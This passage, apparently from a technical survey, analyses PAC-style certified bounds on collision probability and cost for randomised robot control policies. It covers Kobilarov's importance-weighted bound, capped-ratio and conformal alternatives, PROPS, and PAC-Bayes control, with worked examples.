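Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin, (α/2) · E[X²] + ln(1/δ)/(αN).

One unknown is left, the second moment E[X²], which is the average of the squared weighted cost. If no run can cost more than b, it is at most b² times the average squared weight. The logarithm of the average squared weight is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Rényi divergence of order 2:

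D2( π_new ‖ π_old ) = ln E_old[ w² ] = ln ∫ π_new(θ)² / π_old(θ) dθ

D2 is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because E[X²] ≤ b² · e^D2, we can now compute every part of the margin.

Usually there are several predecessors. With M runs from each of L earlier distributions, N becomes LM, each run gets a weight relative to the distribution that produced it, and the divergence term becomes an average over the L predecessors. This is Kobilarov's Proposition 1. With confidence 1 − δ,

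μ ≤ m + (α/(2L)) · Σ bᵢ² · exp( D2(π_new ‖ πᵢ) ) + ln(1/δ)/(αLM)

where the sum runs over the predecessors and bᵢ is the maximum cost in batch i.

Kobilarov states the result for the α that minimises the right-hand side. But his proof fixes α, and m depends on both α and the outcomes of the runs, so minimising over α after the runs goes slightly beyond what the proof covers. A team can avoid this by choosing the α that minimises the last two terms, which do not depend on the outcomes. The proof also takes the new distribution as given, but in practice the same runs usually help to choose it, which creates a separate selection problem.

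### How the three terms behave

The first term, m, is the robust estimate of the cost. The second is a penalty for the distance between the new distribution and the old ones, and the third is a penalty for the limited number of runs.

If α stays fixed while the number of runs grows, the third term shrinks in proportion to 1/(LM), but the second doesn't shrink at all. To benefit from more runs, the team has to reduce α as well. Let V be the average of bᵢ² · exp(D2) over the predecessors. The best choice is α = √( 2 ln(1/δ)/(LM · V) ), which makes the last two terms equal. Their sum, the slack, is then

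√( 2V · ln(1/δ)/(LM) )

so halving it takes four times as many runs, as with Hoeffding's margin.

As α gets smaller, the damping fades and m approaches the ordinary weighted average. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence and a shift of one standard deviation, α is 0.047. A run with a weight of 12.2 that ends in a collision then counts as 11.7, while a weight of 1,000 would count as about 150. Most batches contain no weights that large, and ψ is needed mainly so that the proof holds for the rare batches that contain them. In Kobilarov's robot simulations, the damped and ordinary estimates were nearly identical.

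Adding runs can loosen the bound, because the second term averages an exponential, and a single earlier distribution far from the new one can make that average large. Suppose five earlier distributions supplied 200 runs each, all had the same width, and their means were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 standard deviations from the new mean. For a 0/1 cost at 95% confidence, the slack is 84% with all 1,000 runs but 17% with only the 400 runs from the nearest two distributions.

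### The price of moving the policy

For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ, the divergence has a simple form, which appears among other places in *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025). If Δ is the difference between their means,

D2 = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

With one parameter, this is the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so it equals 1 after a shift of one standard deviation and 4 after a shift of two.

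When the width changes too, Kobilarov's formula for Gaussians applies. For one parameter, with old standard deviation σ and new standard deviation s, it becomes

D2 = Δ²/(2σ² − s²) + ln( σ² / ( s · √(2σ² − s²) ) )

The table gives the slack for a 0/1 cost with 1,000 runs from one predecessor, δ = 0.05 and one parameter.

| Change to the policy distribution | D2 | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.7% |
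| Mean moves by one standard deviation | 1 | 12.8% |
| Mean moves by two standard deviations | 4 | 57% |
| Width halves | 0.41 | 9.5% |
| Width shrinks to a tenth | 1.96 | 20.6% |
| Mean moves by one standard deviation, width halves | 0.98 | 12.7% |
| Mean moves by one standard deviation, width grows by 30% | 3.55 | 46% |
| Width grows by 42% | infinite | no bound |

These percentages are added to the estimated collision rate. A policy distribution with an estimated collision rate of 3% would get a certified bound of about 16% after moving by one standard deviation, and about 60% after moving by two.

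The slack can also be expressed as lost runs. After a shift of one standard deviation, 1,000 old runs give the same slack as 368 runs of the new version would in the same formula. After a shift of two, they give the same slack as 18 new runs. Small steps therefore keep the slack much lower than large ones do. If a robot's policy shifts by two standard deviations in four equal steps, with 1,000 runs before each, the slack is only 8.8% at each step. However, this takes 4,000 runs in total, and each of the four certificates has its own 5% chance of being false.

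The divergence also adds up over parameters. If three independent gains each move by one standard deviation, D2 is 3 and the slack is 35%. If a small neural network has 1,000 independent weights and each moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, D2 is 10 and the slack is far above 100%, which makes the certificate useless. The theory permits policies of any size, but in practice the accumulated divergence limits it to policies with few parameters or to very small updates.

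Narrowing the distribution also loosens the bound, because the new version concentrates on gains that only a few of the old runs used. In the limit, a single fixed set of gains has an infinite divergence from any bell curve, so this method can never certify it in advance. A team that wants to stop randomising at the end of training has to test the final policy with new runs.

As the last row of the table shows, the formula holds only if 2σ² − s² is positive, so the new standard deviation s must be less than 1.41 times the old one, σ. With several parameters, twice the old covariance matrix minus the new one must be positive definite, so the new variance must be less than twice the old variance in every direction. *Floodgate* (2020), a statistics paper on measuring how much a variable matters, includes this condition in its lemma on Gaussians, but Kobilarov gives the formula without it. If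 the condition fails, the squared weight grows faster in the tails than the old bell curve falls, so its average is infinite and there is no bound. This failure does not show up in the runs, because every weight in a finite batch is finite.

With one parameter, software will report an error when it tries to take the square root of a negative number, but with two parameters it may not. If both variances triple and the mean is unchanged, the two negative factors in the determinant multiply to a positive number, and the formula returns a D2 of −1.1. The slack for 1,000 runs then comes out as 4.5%, lower than with no change to the policy, when the correct value is infinite. An implementation should check the condition before it computes anything else.

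### The bound floor

If none of the earlier runs broke the constraint, m is 0 and the bound equals the slack. The slack is smallest when the distribution has not moved, so for a 0/1 cost the bound can never be lower than

√( 2 · ln(1/δ) / (LM) )

With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, Kobilarov's bound on the violation probability cannot go below 7.7%, even if no run has a violation and the policy does not change. For a fixed policy and 1,000 runs without a violation, Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%, exactly half as much, and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.3%. To certify a violation probability of at most 1%, Kobilarov's bound needs about 60,000 violation-free runs with an unchanged policy, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson.

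The floor comes from the step that replaces E[X²] with b² · e^D2. Suppose the policy has not changed and violates its constraint with probability p. Then X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring changes neither value, so the true second moment is p, but the proof uses the maximum, 1. For a policy that fails in 1% of runs, this makes the second moment a hundred times too large and the slack ten times too large.

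Keeping p in the derivation removes most of the loss when the policy has not changed. With α = 1 and N clean runs, the inequality becomes p ≤ p/2 + ln(1/δ)/N, so p is at most 2 · ln(1/δ)/N. For 1,000 runs that is 0.6%, twice the Clopper–Pearson figure. This is harder when the policy has changed, because a few violations at heavily weighted gains can produce a large second moment even when p is small. But if no weight can exceed some number W, the second moment is at most W · p, and the same calculation with α = 1/W gives a floor of 2W · ln(1/δ)/N. With W = 3 and 1,000 runs, the floor is 1.8%.

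In *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove a limit on how accurately any estimator can evaluate one policy using data from another. They also study a smooth transformation of the importance weights as an alternative to cutting them off.

### Capping the ratio

A team can also guarantee a cap on the weights by restricting the new policy. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from the same reweighting identity. They set the acceptable risk and compute how far the new policy may depart from one already known to be safe, whereas Kobilarov computes the risk of a given new distribution.

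Their policies choose each action a at random with a known probability. Let π_safe be the safe policy, π_new the improved but untested one, and c the cap. The robot or program then uses a compromise:

π_c(a) ∝ min( π_new(a), c · π_safe(a) )

The compromise is the safe policy when c is very small and the new policy when c is very large. A program can sample from the compromise by proposing an action a from π_safe and accepting it with probability min(1, π_new(a)/(c · π_safe(a))), repeating until it accepts one.

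The procedure uses data from the safe policy to choose c. Starting with the smallest candidate, it reweights the recorded losses for each c, adds a penalty as if the next, unseen action had the worst possible loss, and compares the total with the permitted risk. It stops at the first c whose total exceeds the permitted risk and keeps the previous one. This rule also accounts for using the same data to choose the policy and certify it.

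Unlike Kobilarov's guarantee, this one limits the average loss over all the data sets that the team might have collected. It therefore combines the chance of misleading data and the chance of a failure on the next action into one number, with no separate confidence level. The limit is slightly higher than the permitted risk, by an amount that depends on how much c would change if one observation were different. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation after several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

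They tested the cap on tasks such as selecting training data and a synthetic version of molecular design, but not on robot control. In the design task, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible without the cap. Moderate caps kept the risk at the chosen level and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones.

### Conformal bounds that follow the controller

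Reweighting requires a policy that chooses actions at random. Many robot controllers are deterministic, so there is no likelihood ratio to compute between their old and new versions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the physical effect of an update on the robot's runs.

The controller uses an approximate model of the robot, a safety margin r, and a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when the robot is in a safe position and zero at the edge of the safe set. At every moment, the controller picks the command closest to the desired one, subject to a limit on how fast h may fall according to the model. The limit gets stricter as r grows. If the model's error never exceeds r during a run, the robot stays safe throughout.

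The question is then how large r has to be. Each run gets a score, the largest model error that occurred in it. Conformal prediction bounds the score of the next run by taking one of the highest scores seen so far, much like the bound on the value at risk in the previous section. With 200 runs, a 10% limit on the share of runs above the threshold and 95% confidence, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the 198th score in ascending order. (The exact binomial calculation would allow the 188th. They use Hoeffding's margin, which is looser.)

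The difficulty is circular because the threshold determines r, r changes the controller, and the new controller takes the robot through different states, where the model may be worse. In a small example from the paper, a robot on a line must stay at x ≥ 0. In the model, a positive command increases x, but in reality it decreases x. A first controller always gives a small negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. The model errors in these runs yield a margin of about 1.3. With that margin, the new controller gives a strong positive command intended to keep the robot safe, but the command drives it out of the safe set on every run.

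Their remedy is to add an allowance for the update itself. If q is the threshold measured under the current controller, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · | r′ − r |

where κ limits how much the score of a run can change per unit change in the margin. When κ is below 1, there is a direct solution. If q is below r, for example, the next margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With κ = 0.3, a current margin of 2.75 and a measured threshold of 2.30, the next margin is 2.40. The new controller then has a valid bound before its first run, as in Kobilarov's method, and its runs provide the threshold for the next update.

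The same group had introduced the idea in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). Pedestrians react to how a car drives, so data collected around a slow car do not describe what happens when the car accelerates. The allowance in that paper covers the largest change in a pedestrian's path that a given change in the car's plan could cause.

The allowance in this approach grows in proportion to the size of the update, whereas the slack in Kobilarov's bound grows exponentially with the squared shift. Unlike Kobilarov's method, however, this approach requires the robot, the model and the controller all to respond smoothly to small changes, with known limits on how strongly they respond. The value of κ derived from these limits grows exponentially with the length of a run, so for long runs the allowance may be too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and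 colleagues suggest estimating κ from data instead, which somewhat reduces the confidence of the guarantee. With either method, the guarantee fails if the κ used is too small.

A simulation tested the method on a point robot moving through a maze of 17 circular obstacles, with 200 runs for each of 20 updates and κ = 0.3. The margin settled at 2.38 within about two updates. In the final test of 500 runs, the model error stayed below the margin in 99.8% of runs, above the 90% target. Calibrating only once achieved 66.8%, and updating without the allowance achieved 87.2%, both below the target. No robot collided under any of the three methods, because a model error above the margin does not always lead to a collision. With no margin, 73.8% of runs were unsafe.

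A simulated quadcopter had to pass through a corridor between columns. With the initial margin of 2, it tried to fly around the obstacles entirely. A single calibration reduced the margin to 0.67, which was still so large that the quadcopter got stuck. Repeated updates lowered it further, until the quadcopter could fly through the corridor while keeping the required distance from the columns. The proof that the margin converges requires κ to be below 1/3, but this experiment used 0.6, so the proof does not cover the convergence observed in this simulation.

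## The first demonstrations: a point robot and a simulated quadrotor

Kobilarov tested his bound in simulation on the point mass crossing a plane between circular obstacles and on a quadrotor flying through a cluttered city at 20 m/s. In both cases, a standard learning method improved the policy without using the bound.

### The point robot's controller

Control engineers call the point robot a *double integrator*, because its command sets the acceleration and the position follows by integrating twice. Written out, the controller's sum of goal pull, velocity correction and obstacle force is

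u = kp · (p_goal − p) + kd · (v_goal − v) + ko · φ

Here v_goal is the robot's desired velocity on arrival. The obstacle force φ can either push the robot away from the obstacles or act at right angles to its velocity, which turns the robot without changing its speed. An upper limit on the size of u keeps the commands physically possible.

For each run, the simulator draws the starting state, the goal and the disturbances from Gaussian distributions. It draws the three gains kp, kd and ko from a separate Gaussian, the policy distribution, whose mean starts at 1 for every gain. Learning changes only the policy distribution's mean and covariance.

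The paper doesn't give the noise level, the run length, the obstacle radii or the initial covariance. Anyone who rebuilds the example has to choose these values, so their percentages will probably differ from the paper's, though the behaviour should be the same.

### Reward-weighted regression

After 200 runs, the robot updates the policy distribution by *reward-weighted regression*, which makes the gains from low-cost runs more likely. Run j, with gains θⱼ and cost Jⱼ, gets a share of the total weight equal to

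qⱼ = exp(−λJⱼ) / Σ exp(−λJᵢ)

where the sum covers all 200 runs. The shares then determine the new Gaussian:

new mean = Σ qⱼ · θⱼ

new covariance = Σ qⱼ · (θⱼ − new mean)(θⱼ − new mean)ᵀ

These shares determine the new policy, while the likelihood ratios in the bound are used to estimate how well it will perform.

If three runs have position gains of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and costs of 4, 2 and 1, their shares with λ = 1 are 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. Weighting the runs by these shares raises the mean gain from 1.0 to 1.27 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.22.

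The number λ controls how greedy the update is. If λ is close to 0, all runs get nearly equal weight and the distribution barely moves. If it is very large, the best run gets almost all the weight and the covariance shrinks to nearly zero, which makes the next bound useless. Kobilarov chooses λ adaptively but does not give the rule.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the method for robot arms that must learn which motor commands move the hand as desired. Gradient methods were too slow for this task, and random search could propose commands unsuitable for a physical robot. Their version fits the commands as a function of the arm's state, giving more weight to commands that earned higher rewards. In simulation, a three-joint arm needed about two hours of real-time training and a seven-joint arm about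 six. Kobilarov's gains do not depend on the state, so in his version the regression reduces to a weighted average.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that weighting of this kind can change which policy is best, contrary to what Peters and Schaal believed. Štrupl and colleagues also proved that reward-weighted regression reaches the best policy, but only if the rewards enter linearly and the policy can take any form. The point robot meets neither condition, since its weights are exponential and its policy is a Gaussian over three gains.

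Exponential weights favour gains whose cost varies from run to run. Suppose one set of gains always produces a cost of 1, while another produces 0 in half of the runs and 3 in the other half. The second set has a higher average cost, 1.5, but with λ = 1 its runs get about 40% more weight on average. A robot could therefore learn to prefer gains that usually give a quick trip but occasionally cause a crash. The bound makes no assumption about the update rule, so these crashes would still raise both the estimated collision rate and the certified bound.

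### From the update to the bound

The program then uses the new Gaussian to reweight the stored runs and computes the three-term bound from the previous section separately for collisions and for the cost J. If both bounds are low enough, training can stop. Otherwise, the program uses the new Gaussian to generate the next 200 runs.

A single batch of 200 runs would give a very loose bound. At 95% confidence, the slack on the collision probability is 24% if one gain changes by as much as in the example above, and 44% if all three gains do so independently. Kobilarov therefore pools the runs from up to ten past iterations, for a maximum of 2,000 runs.

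The bound on expected cost also requires the maximum cost b for each batch. Kobilarov's suggested cost grows with the square of the final distance from the goal, and Gaussian disturbances have no upper limit, so the cost has no true maximum unless the engineer caps it. Kobilarov does not explain how he chose b.

### What the final 10% consists of

At the start of training, about 30% of the point robot's runs end in a collision. Over the following iterations, the bound on the expected cost comes close to the estimate, and the bound on the collision probability falls below 10%. By iteration 28, the last one Kobilarov shows, the robot has made 5,600 runs. The bound uses at most the latest 2,000 of them.

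Much of that final figure is due to the number of runs. With 2,000 runs at 95% confidence, the bound cannot fall below 5.5%. The paper states a confidence level only for the quadrotor; at 99%, the minimum would be 6.8%. If the final bound is just under 10%, the 5.5% minimum makes up more than half of it. The remaining 4.5 percentage points cover both the estimated collisions and the movement of the policy distribution, so the estimated collision rate must be below 4.5% and could be far lower with little visible effect on the bound.

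The floor also affects the shape of the curve. The first bound uses only 200 runs, which puts the floor at 17.3%. As the window fills to 2,000 runs, the floor drops by almost 12 points, even if the robot learns nothing.

A bound below 10% also requires the learning to have nearly stopped. Suppose the means stay fixed and each update narrows the distributions of all three gains by 10%. The slack measured against the ten previous distributions is then 10.4%, so the bound exceeds 10% even if there are no collisions.

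For comparison, suppose the team fixed the final policy distribution and made 200 fresh runs. If four ended in a collision, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 4.5%, less than half of what Kobilarov's bound achieved with ten times as many runs. But the team would have to make those 200 runs first, and his method gives a bound without them. The runs are easy to make in a simulator, but on a physical robot the first runs of a bad policy can destroy the machine, so a loose bound beforehand may be more useful than a tight one that requires running the policy.

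### The quadrotor

The second robot is a simulated AscTec Pelican, a research drone with four rotors, whose model Kobilarov had fitted to experimental data. Its state has 12 dimensions: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The controller has four inputs, the total lift F and three torques. The drone accelerates according to

mass · acceleration = lift + gravity + δ

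where δ is a random force that stands for gusts and the disturbed air near walls. The lift always points along the drone's own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways.

Each of the three components of the random force δ has a standard deviation of 3 newtons. The drone has a mass of about 1 kg and weighs about 10 newtons, so the total random force is typically around half its weight. A steady sideways push of 3 newtons, if uncorrected, would move the drone 1.5 metres off course in one second, during which it covers 20 metres. The drone also starts each flight with an error in its estimate of its position.

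The policy has several layers. A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, first produces a series of intermediate goals. A slow control loop calculates the force needed to steer the drone from one goal to the next, and a fast loop tilts the drone so that the rotors supply that force. Since the drone will not follow the path exactly, another controller pushes it away from obstacles. Learning adjusts the gains, of which the position, velocity and obstacle gains matter most. The bound covers all the layers together.

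Each iteration again has 200 runs, but the bound is computed from only the last five iterations, or 1,000 runs. At 95% confidence, the bound cannot fall below 7.7% with that many runs.

In the first test, the drone flies to a fixed goal. More than half of the early flights end in a collision, but within a few iterations the cost settles and collisions become much rarer. The paper reports the reduced collision probability as around 15% in the text but less than 10% in the plot's caption.

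The text describes the 15% as the probability of collision. If that is right, the bound was at least 22.7%, because it exceeds the estimate by at least 7.7 points. The two figures would agree if 15% were instead the bound and the caption referred to the estimate, which would then be at most 7.3% and so below 10%.

On either reading, the drone crashes far too often. Kobilarov called the collision bound "still too high to be practical" and said he only wanted to illustrate how it behaves. He also thought his control strategy was probably unsuited to flying so fast through such tight spaces. More runs would bring the bound closer to the true collision rate, but a valid bound could not fall much below that rate, so a drone that crashes on one flight in ten needs a better controller first.

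### Random goals on a campus

In the second test, the drone crosses a model of a university campus. It must stay below 100 feet and may not fly over buildings. The simulator picks each flight's goal uniformly at random along the northern boundary. The drone collides less often than in the city because the campus has more open space.

Kobilarov made the goal random so that the bound would apply to "any future desired goal in that environment". But the bound holds only for a goal picked at random in the same way, not for each goal separately. As with the warehouses in the earlier example, the average can be low even if the drone always crashes along one stretch of the boundary.

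Averaging over gusts is less of a problem than averaging over destinations. Nobody knows before take-off what the gusts will be, but the operator knows the destination and wants to know the risk of flying there.

A bound on the average collision probability still limits how many goals can be dangerous. If the average is at most B, the share of goals with a collision probability of x or more is at most B/x. With a certified bound of 20%, for example, at most 40% of the goals can have a collision probability of 50% or more, and at most 20% can be certain to end in a collision. The bound does not show which goals these are.

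Statisticians have studied the same gap in the theory of prediction. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider prediction intervals, which have to contain a future value with a stated probability. Existing methods can guarantee this on average over a population, but an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. On the campus, for example, the goals lie along a continuous line, so the runs contain at most one flight to any particular place. To say more about that place, an engineer has to assume that flights to nearby goals carry similar risks.

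Guarantees for large groups of cases are easier, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures that provide them for prediction intervals. A drone operator could similarly divide the boundary into ten stretches and certify each one. But 1,000 runs would leave only about 100 per stretch, which would raise the lowest value Kobilarov's bound can take from 7.7% to 24%. For all ten certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, that minimum would have to rise to 33%.

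### The reviews

The conference published six reviews of the paper and the author's reply. Several reviewers liked the idea, and one thought the bound could be a practical way to decide when a learning method has converged. Reviewers criticized the tightness of the bound, the starting policy and the lack of an algorithm that uses the bound.

One reviewer doubted whether the bound was tight enough to be meaningful, and Kobilarov answered that his simulations suggested it could be. In the plots, the bound approaches the estimated collision rate. But the bound is that estimate plus two positive terms, so it always lies above the estimate, and the plots cannot show whether it lies above the true collision rate as often as it should. A proper check would repeat the whole training many times and compare each bound with the collision rate over many new runs, much as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager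 later did for fixed policies.

The plots are also weak evidence that the bound is tight. If the quadrotor's estimated collision rate really was 15%, the bound would be at least one and a half times that. By comparison, if 150 out of 1,000 fresh runs of a fixed policy ended in a collision, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 17%.

Another reviewer asked how much the bound depends on α, which sets the strength of the damping. Kobilarov replied that the best value was typically close to the one given by a closed formula. If so, fixing α in advance, as his proof requires, should loosen the bound only slightly.

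Two reviewers asked about the starting policy. One found a 50% collision rate very high and wanted evidence that hand-picked gains could not do better. The other wanted to see results for different starting policies. Kobilarov replied that he always set the mean of the initial gains to 1, without tuning them by hand. With these gains, the drone flies stably if there are no disturbances and the obstacles have simple convex shapes. He wanted to show that complex obstacles and strong disturbances make it necessary to adapt the policy.

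This explains where the 50% came from, but not whether an experienced engineer could have matched the learned policy in an afternoon. That question affects how impressive the learning is more than it affects the bound, which is valid from any starting point. However, starting far from good gains requires more movement to reach them, which loosens the bounds during training.

The same reviewer pointed out a resemblance to chance-constrained control, in which a planner chooses commands that keep the probability of breaking a constraint within a limit. Kobilarov thanked the reviewers for the references, but the published paper does not discuss this work.

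The most serious objection was that the paper offered a bound but no algorithm that used it, which led one reviewer to call the analysis "half-complete". The quadrotor had learned by reward-weighted regression alone, so the fall in collisions is no evidence that the bound makes a robot safer. Another reviewer seems to have believed that the quadrotor had learned by lowering the bound, and asked for a comparison with a robot that simply minimises its average cost. This reviewer expected a robot trained on the bound to collide less but perform worse on average.

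Kobilarov replied that he had meant the bound only as a certificate for policies from any source. He promised to add a comparison on the drone model to the revised paper, but the published version does not contain one, and its conclusion leaves algorithms that minimise the bound to future work. His group later built such algorithms. In *Robust Policy Search for an Agile Ground Vehicle Under Perception Uncertainty*, Sefati, Mishra and colleagues used one to train a small ground vehicle to drive around pedestrians.

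## Training a policy to lower its certified bound

In 2015, Kobilarov computed his bound only after reward-weighted regression had chosen the policy. *Robust policy search with applications to safe vehicle navigation* (Sheckells, Garimella and Kobilarov, 2017) presents PAC Robust Policy Search (PROPS), an algorithm that instead searches for the policy distribution with the lowest certified bound on expected cost.

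### What the search minimises

Minimising the reweighted cost estimate alone can make an untested policy look safe. Suppose a policy has one gain, and all 1,000 old runs ended in a collision. If the search moves the mean of that gain ten standard deviations away, every old run gets a weight close to zero, so the estimated collision rate is also close to zero, even though the robot has never tried gains in that range.

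PROPS minimises Kobilarov's whole bound, which is the damped cost estimate plus penalties for the distance from the old distributions and for the limited number of runs. At ten standard deviations the distance penalty is extremely large, so the search stays near gains for which it has data. *Using Data-Driven Domain Randomization to Transfer Robust Control Policies to Mobile Robots*, by Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues, sets out the full loop. The program draws a batch of policies from the current distribution, runs each one, finds the distribution and the α that give the lowest bound, and repeats until the bound is below a chosen threshold. Because the same runs determine the distribution, α and the bound, the minimised bound needs a further argument before it can serve as a certificate.

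Including α in the search reduces the distance penalty. With 1,000 runs, a 0/1 cost and 95% confidence, the two penalties add up to 12.8% after a shift of one standard deviation and 57% after two, as given earlier for the best α. If α stayed at the value that is best for an unchanged policy, they would add up to 14% and 215%.

The cost in these papers is a weighted sum of penalties for hard acceleration, leaving the track, driving at the wrong speed and coming close to obstacles. The team cannot tell from a low bound on this cost how often the vehicle crashes, so it has to compute the separate bound on the violation probability. PAC-NMPC, a related method that repeatedly optimises the policy during flight, minimises a weighted sum of both bounds. *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function* (2023) describes the weight as chosen heuristically.

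### An automatic limit on the step

Most learning methods need a setting for how far the policy may move at each update, like the λ in reward-weighted regression. In PROPS the distance term takes over this job. Suppose that the estimated collision rate is 30% and falls by 10 percentage points for every standard deviation that the mean moves. The estimate alone would favour a move of three standard deviations, to 0%. The bound is lowest much earlier:

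| Old runs | Best step (standard deviations) | Estimated collision rate | Slack | Bound after the step | Bound without moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 26.2% | 26.3% | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 21.2% | 11.4% | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.44 | 15.6% | 6.9% | 22.5% | 32.4% |

With little data the policy hardly moves, and a hundred times more data allows a step about four times as long.

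If an engineer sets the maximum cost b too high, the policy still improves, but far more slowly than the data would allow. For example, if the true maximum is 1 but b is set to 10, the slack is ten times larger, and with 1,000 runs the best step shrinks from 0.88 to 0.13 standard deviations.

Minimising a bound also makes errors in its formula more dangerous. As described earlier, the formula for D2 can return a negative number when several variances more than double, although the true divergence is infinite. This case might never arise when a program only evaluates the bound, but a search that minimises the bound may jump into that region and would then stay there, because the false bound is lower than any true one.

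PROPS can use a window of several past batches at once, as Kobilarov did. If the mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations at each update and each batch has 200 runs, the slack is 17.7% with the latest batch alone and 10.0% with the latest five. It rises to 18.4% with the latest ten, because the oldest batches are too far from the new policy. A long window also limits how far the policy can move at each update, since the search has to stay close to every distribution in the window.

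Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses a confidence bound to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance level and a probability δ, and the algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning a policy that performs below that level. This suits a team that already has a working policy and would rather keep it than risk a worse one.

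### Scoring single commands

PROPS gets one cost from each run. If a vehicle drives well for a minute and then clips an obstacle, the cost does not show which command was at fault. *Actor-Critic PAC Robust Policy Search* (Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the cost of a run with the *advantage* of each command. This is the reward the robot can expect after giving that command, minus the reward it can expect on average from the same state under the old policy. The algorithm minimises an upper confidence bound on the negative of the expected advantage, so a low bound means that the new policy is probably better than the old one.

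A hundred runs of 500 steps then supply 50,000 scores instead of 100. However, the steps within a run depend on each other, and the proof in the earlier section requires independent samples, so these scores cannot be treated as 50,000 independent samples. The expected rewards also come from a learned value function, and if that function is wrong, the bound can be wrong even with unlimited data. The bound also measures improvement over the old policy, so if the old policy crashes half the time, a policy that is certainly better may still crash often.

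Sheckells and colleagues compared this version with the original PROPS on a simulated navigation task for a fast ground vehicle. They describe this version as more data-efficient and expect it to find better policies sooner.

### Driving around pedestrians

Sefati and colleagues used the actor-critic version to train a one-fifth-scale car that shares an oval track with pedestrians. The car's detector supplies an uncertainty ellipse around each pedestrian, and the car's program assigns a probability to each place the pedestrian might be walking to. In training, the simulator draws a destination from these probabilities and moves the pedestrian towards it. In the model, pedestrians ignore the car.

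The first of two learned policies shifts the car sideways by a fixed distance when a pedestrian is near. The second multiplies the shift by the size of the uncertainty ellipse and uses the pedestrian's likely destination to choose the side on which to pass. In 60 of 100 simulated test runs, the first policy drove through places that a pedestrian had more than a 10% chance of heading for. The second did so in 20. The mean distance to the nearest uncertainty ellipse was 0.71 metres for the first policy and 2.01 metres for the second. The first entered an ellipse in five runs and the second in none.

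The gap between 60 and 20 is too large to be luck. Five intrusions against none is weaker evidence, because if both policies had the same intrusion rate, all five would still come from the first policy about 3% of the time. An intrusion also need not be a collision, since the pedestrian may be elsewhere in the ellipse.

The second policy was more cautious than the first only when detections were uncertain. In a lap with perfect detections, it passed within 0.65 metres of a pedestrian, while the first kept at least 0.93 metres away by straying further from the track. With an uncertainty of one metre, the second policy swerved by up to 3.71 metres and stayed 0.91 metres clear of the ellipse. The first swerved by up to 2.62 metres and entered the ellipse.

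On the real car, each policy completed ten successful runs, which bounds its failure rate at 26% with 95% confidence. The detector's measured uncertainty was very small, so Sefati and colleagues also ran tests with artificial ellipses one to two metres in size. The whole comparison concerns the value of information about pedestrians, so it cannot show whether a policy trained to minimise the bound is safer than one trained to minimise the average cost, which is what the reviewer in 2015 wanted to know.

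### Few parameters, or a different bound

The policies in this line of work have few parameters. Kobilarov's point robot has three gains. Sheckells and colleagues trained a policy with eight parameters in simulation and then moved it to a real car. Three of the parameters are for steering, three are for speed, and two set how close an obstacle must be before the car reacts and how far the car then moves aside. Sefati and colleagues add a ninth, an angle that determines when a sharp change of direction is worth attempting.

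Eight parameters are enough because engineers designed the rest by hand, including a steering law with its own proof of stability. The search only tunes this design, so it cannot find a manoeuvre outside it. But the distance term makes it hard to search over many more parameters. If an update can have a total D2 of at most 1, each of eight parameters can move by 0.35 standard deviations, while each of 1,000 can move by only 0.03.

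Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, also train policies by minimising a high-confidence bound, but theirs copes with far more parameters, including those of neural networks. It limits the expected cost in new environments, given N example environments. In a common form, for costs between 0 and 1, such a bound is

expected cost ≤ average cost in the N environments + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

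KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy distribution and one that the team fixed before seeing the examples. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, it is half of D2. KL is under a square root in this bound, whereas D2 is in an exponential in Kobilarov's. If 1,000 weights each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, KL is 5, and 1,000 environments give a margin of 7.8%, while the slack in Kobilarov's bound would be more than 1,100%.

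However, the team has to test the new policies in all N environments, because the bound uses their average cost there. This is easy if the environments are files in a simulator, but a physical robot cannot repeat an old flight with new gains. Kobilarov's method needs only the old runs. The KL term also measures how far the policy distribution has moved since before training began, whereas D2 measures only how far it has moved since the recent batches.

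Even these bounds can be too pessimistic to train on. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) trains controllers on such a bound, but replaces a constant in it that covers the variability of the cost with an estimate from the training runs, because this performs better. As a result, training no longer minimises the proven bound.

### Keeping every policy safe during training

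PROPS aims to produce a good final policy, but the policies it tries along the way may crash often. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to satisfy the safety constraint at every update. The method is called RSGF-RL, after the "robust safe gradient flow" it is based on.

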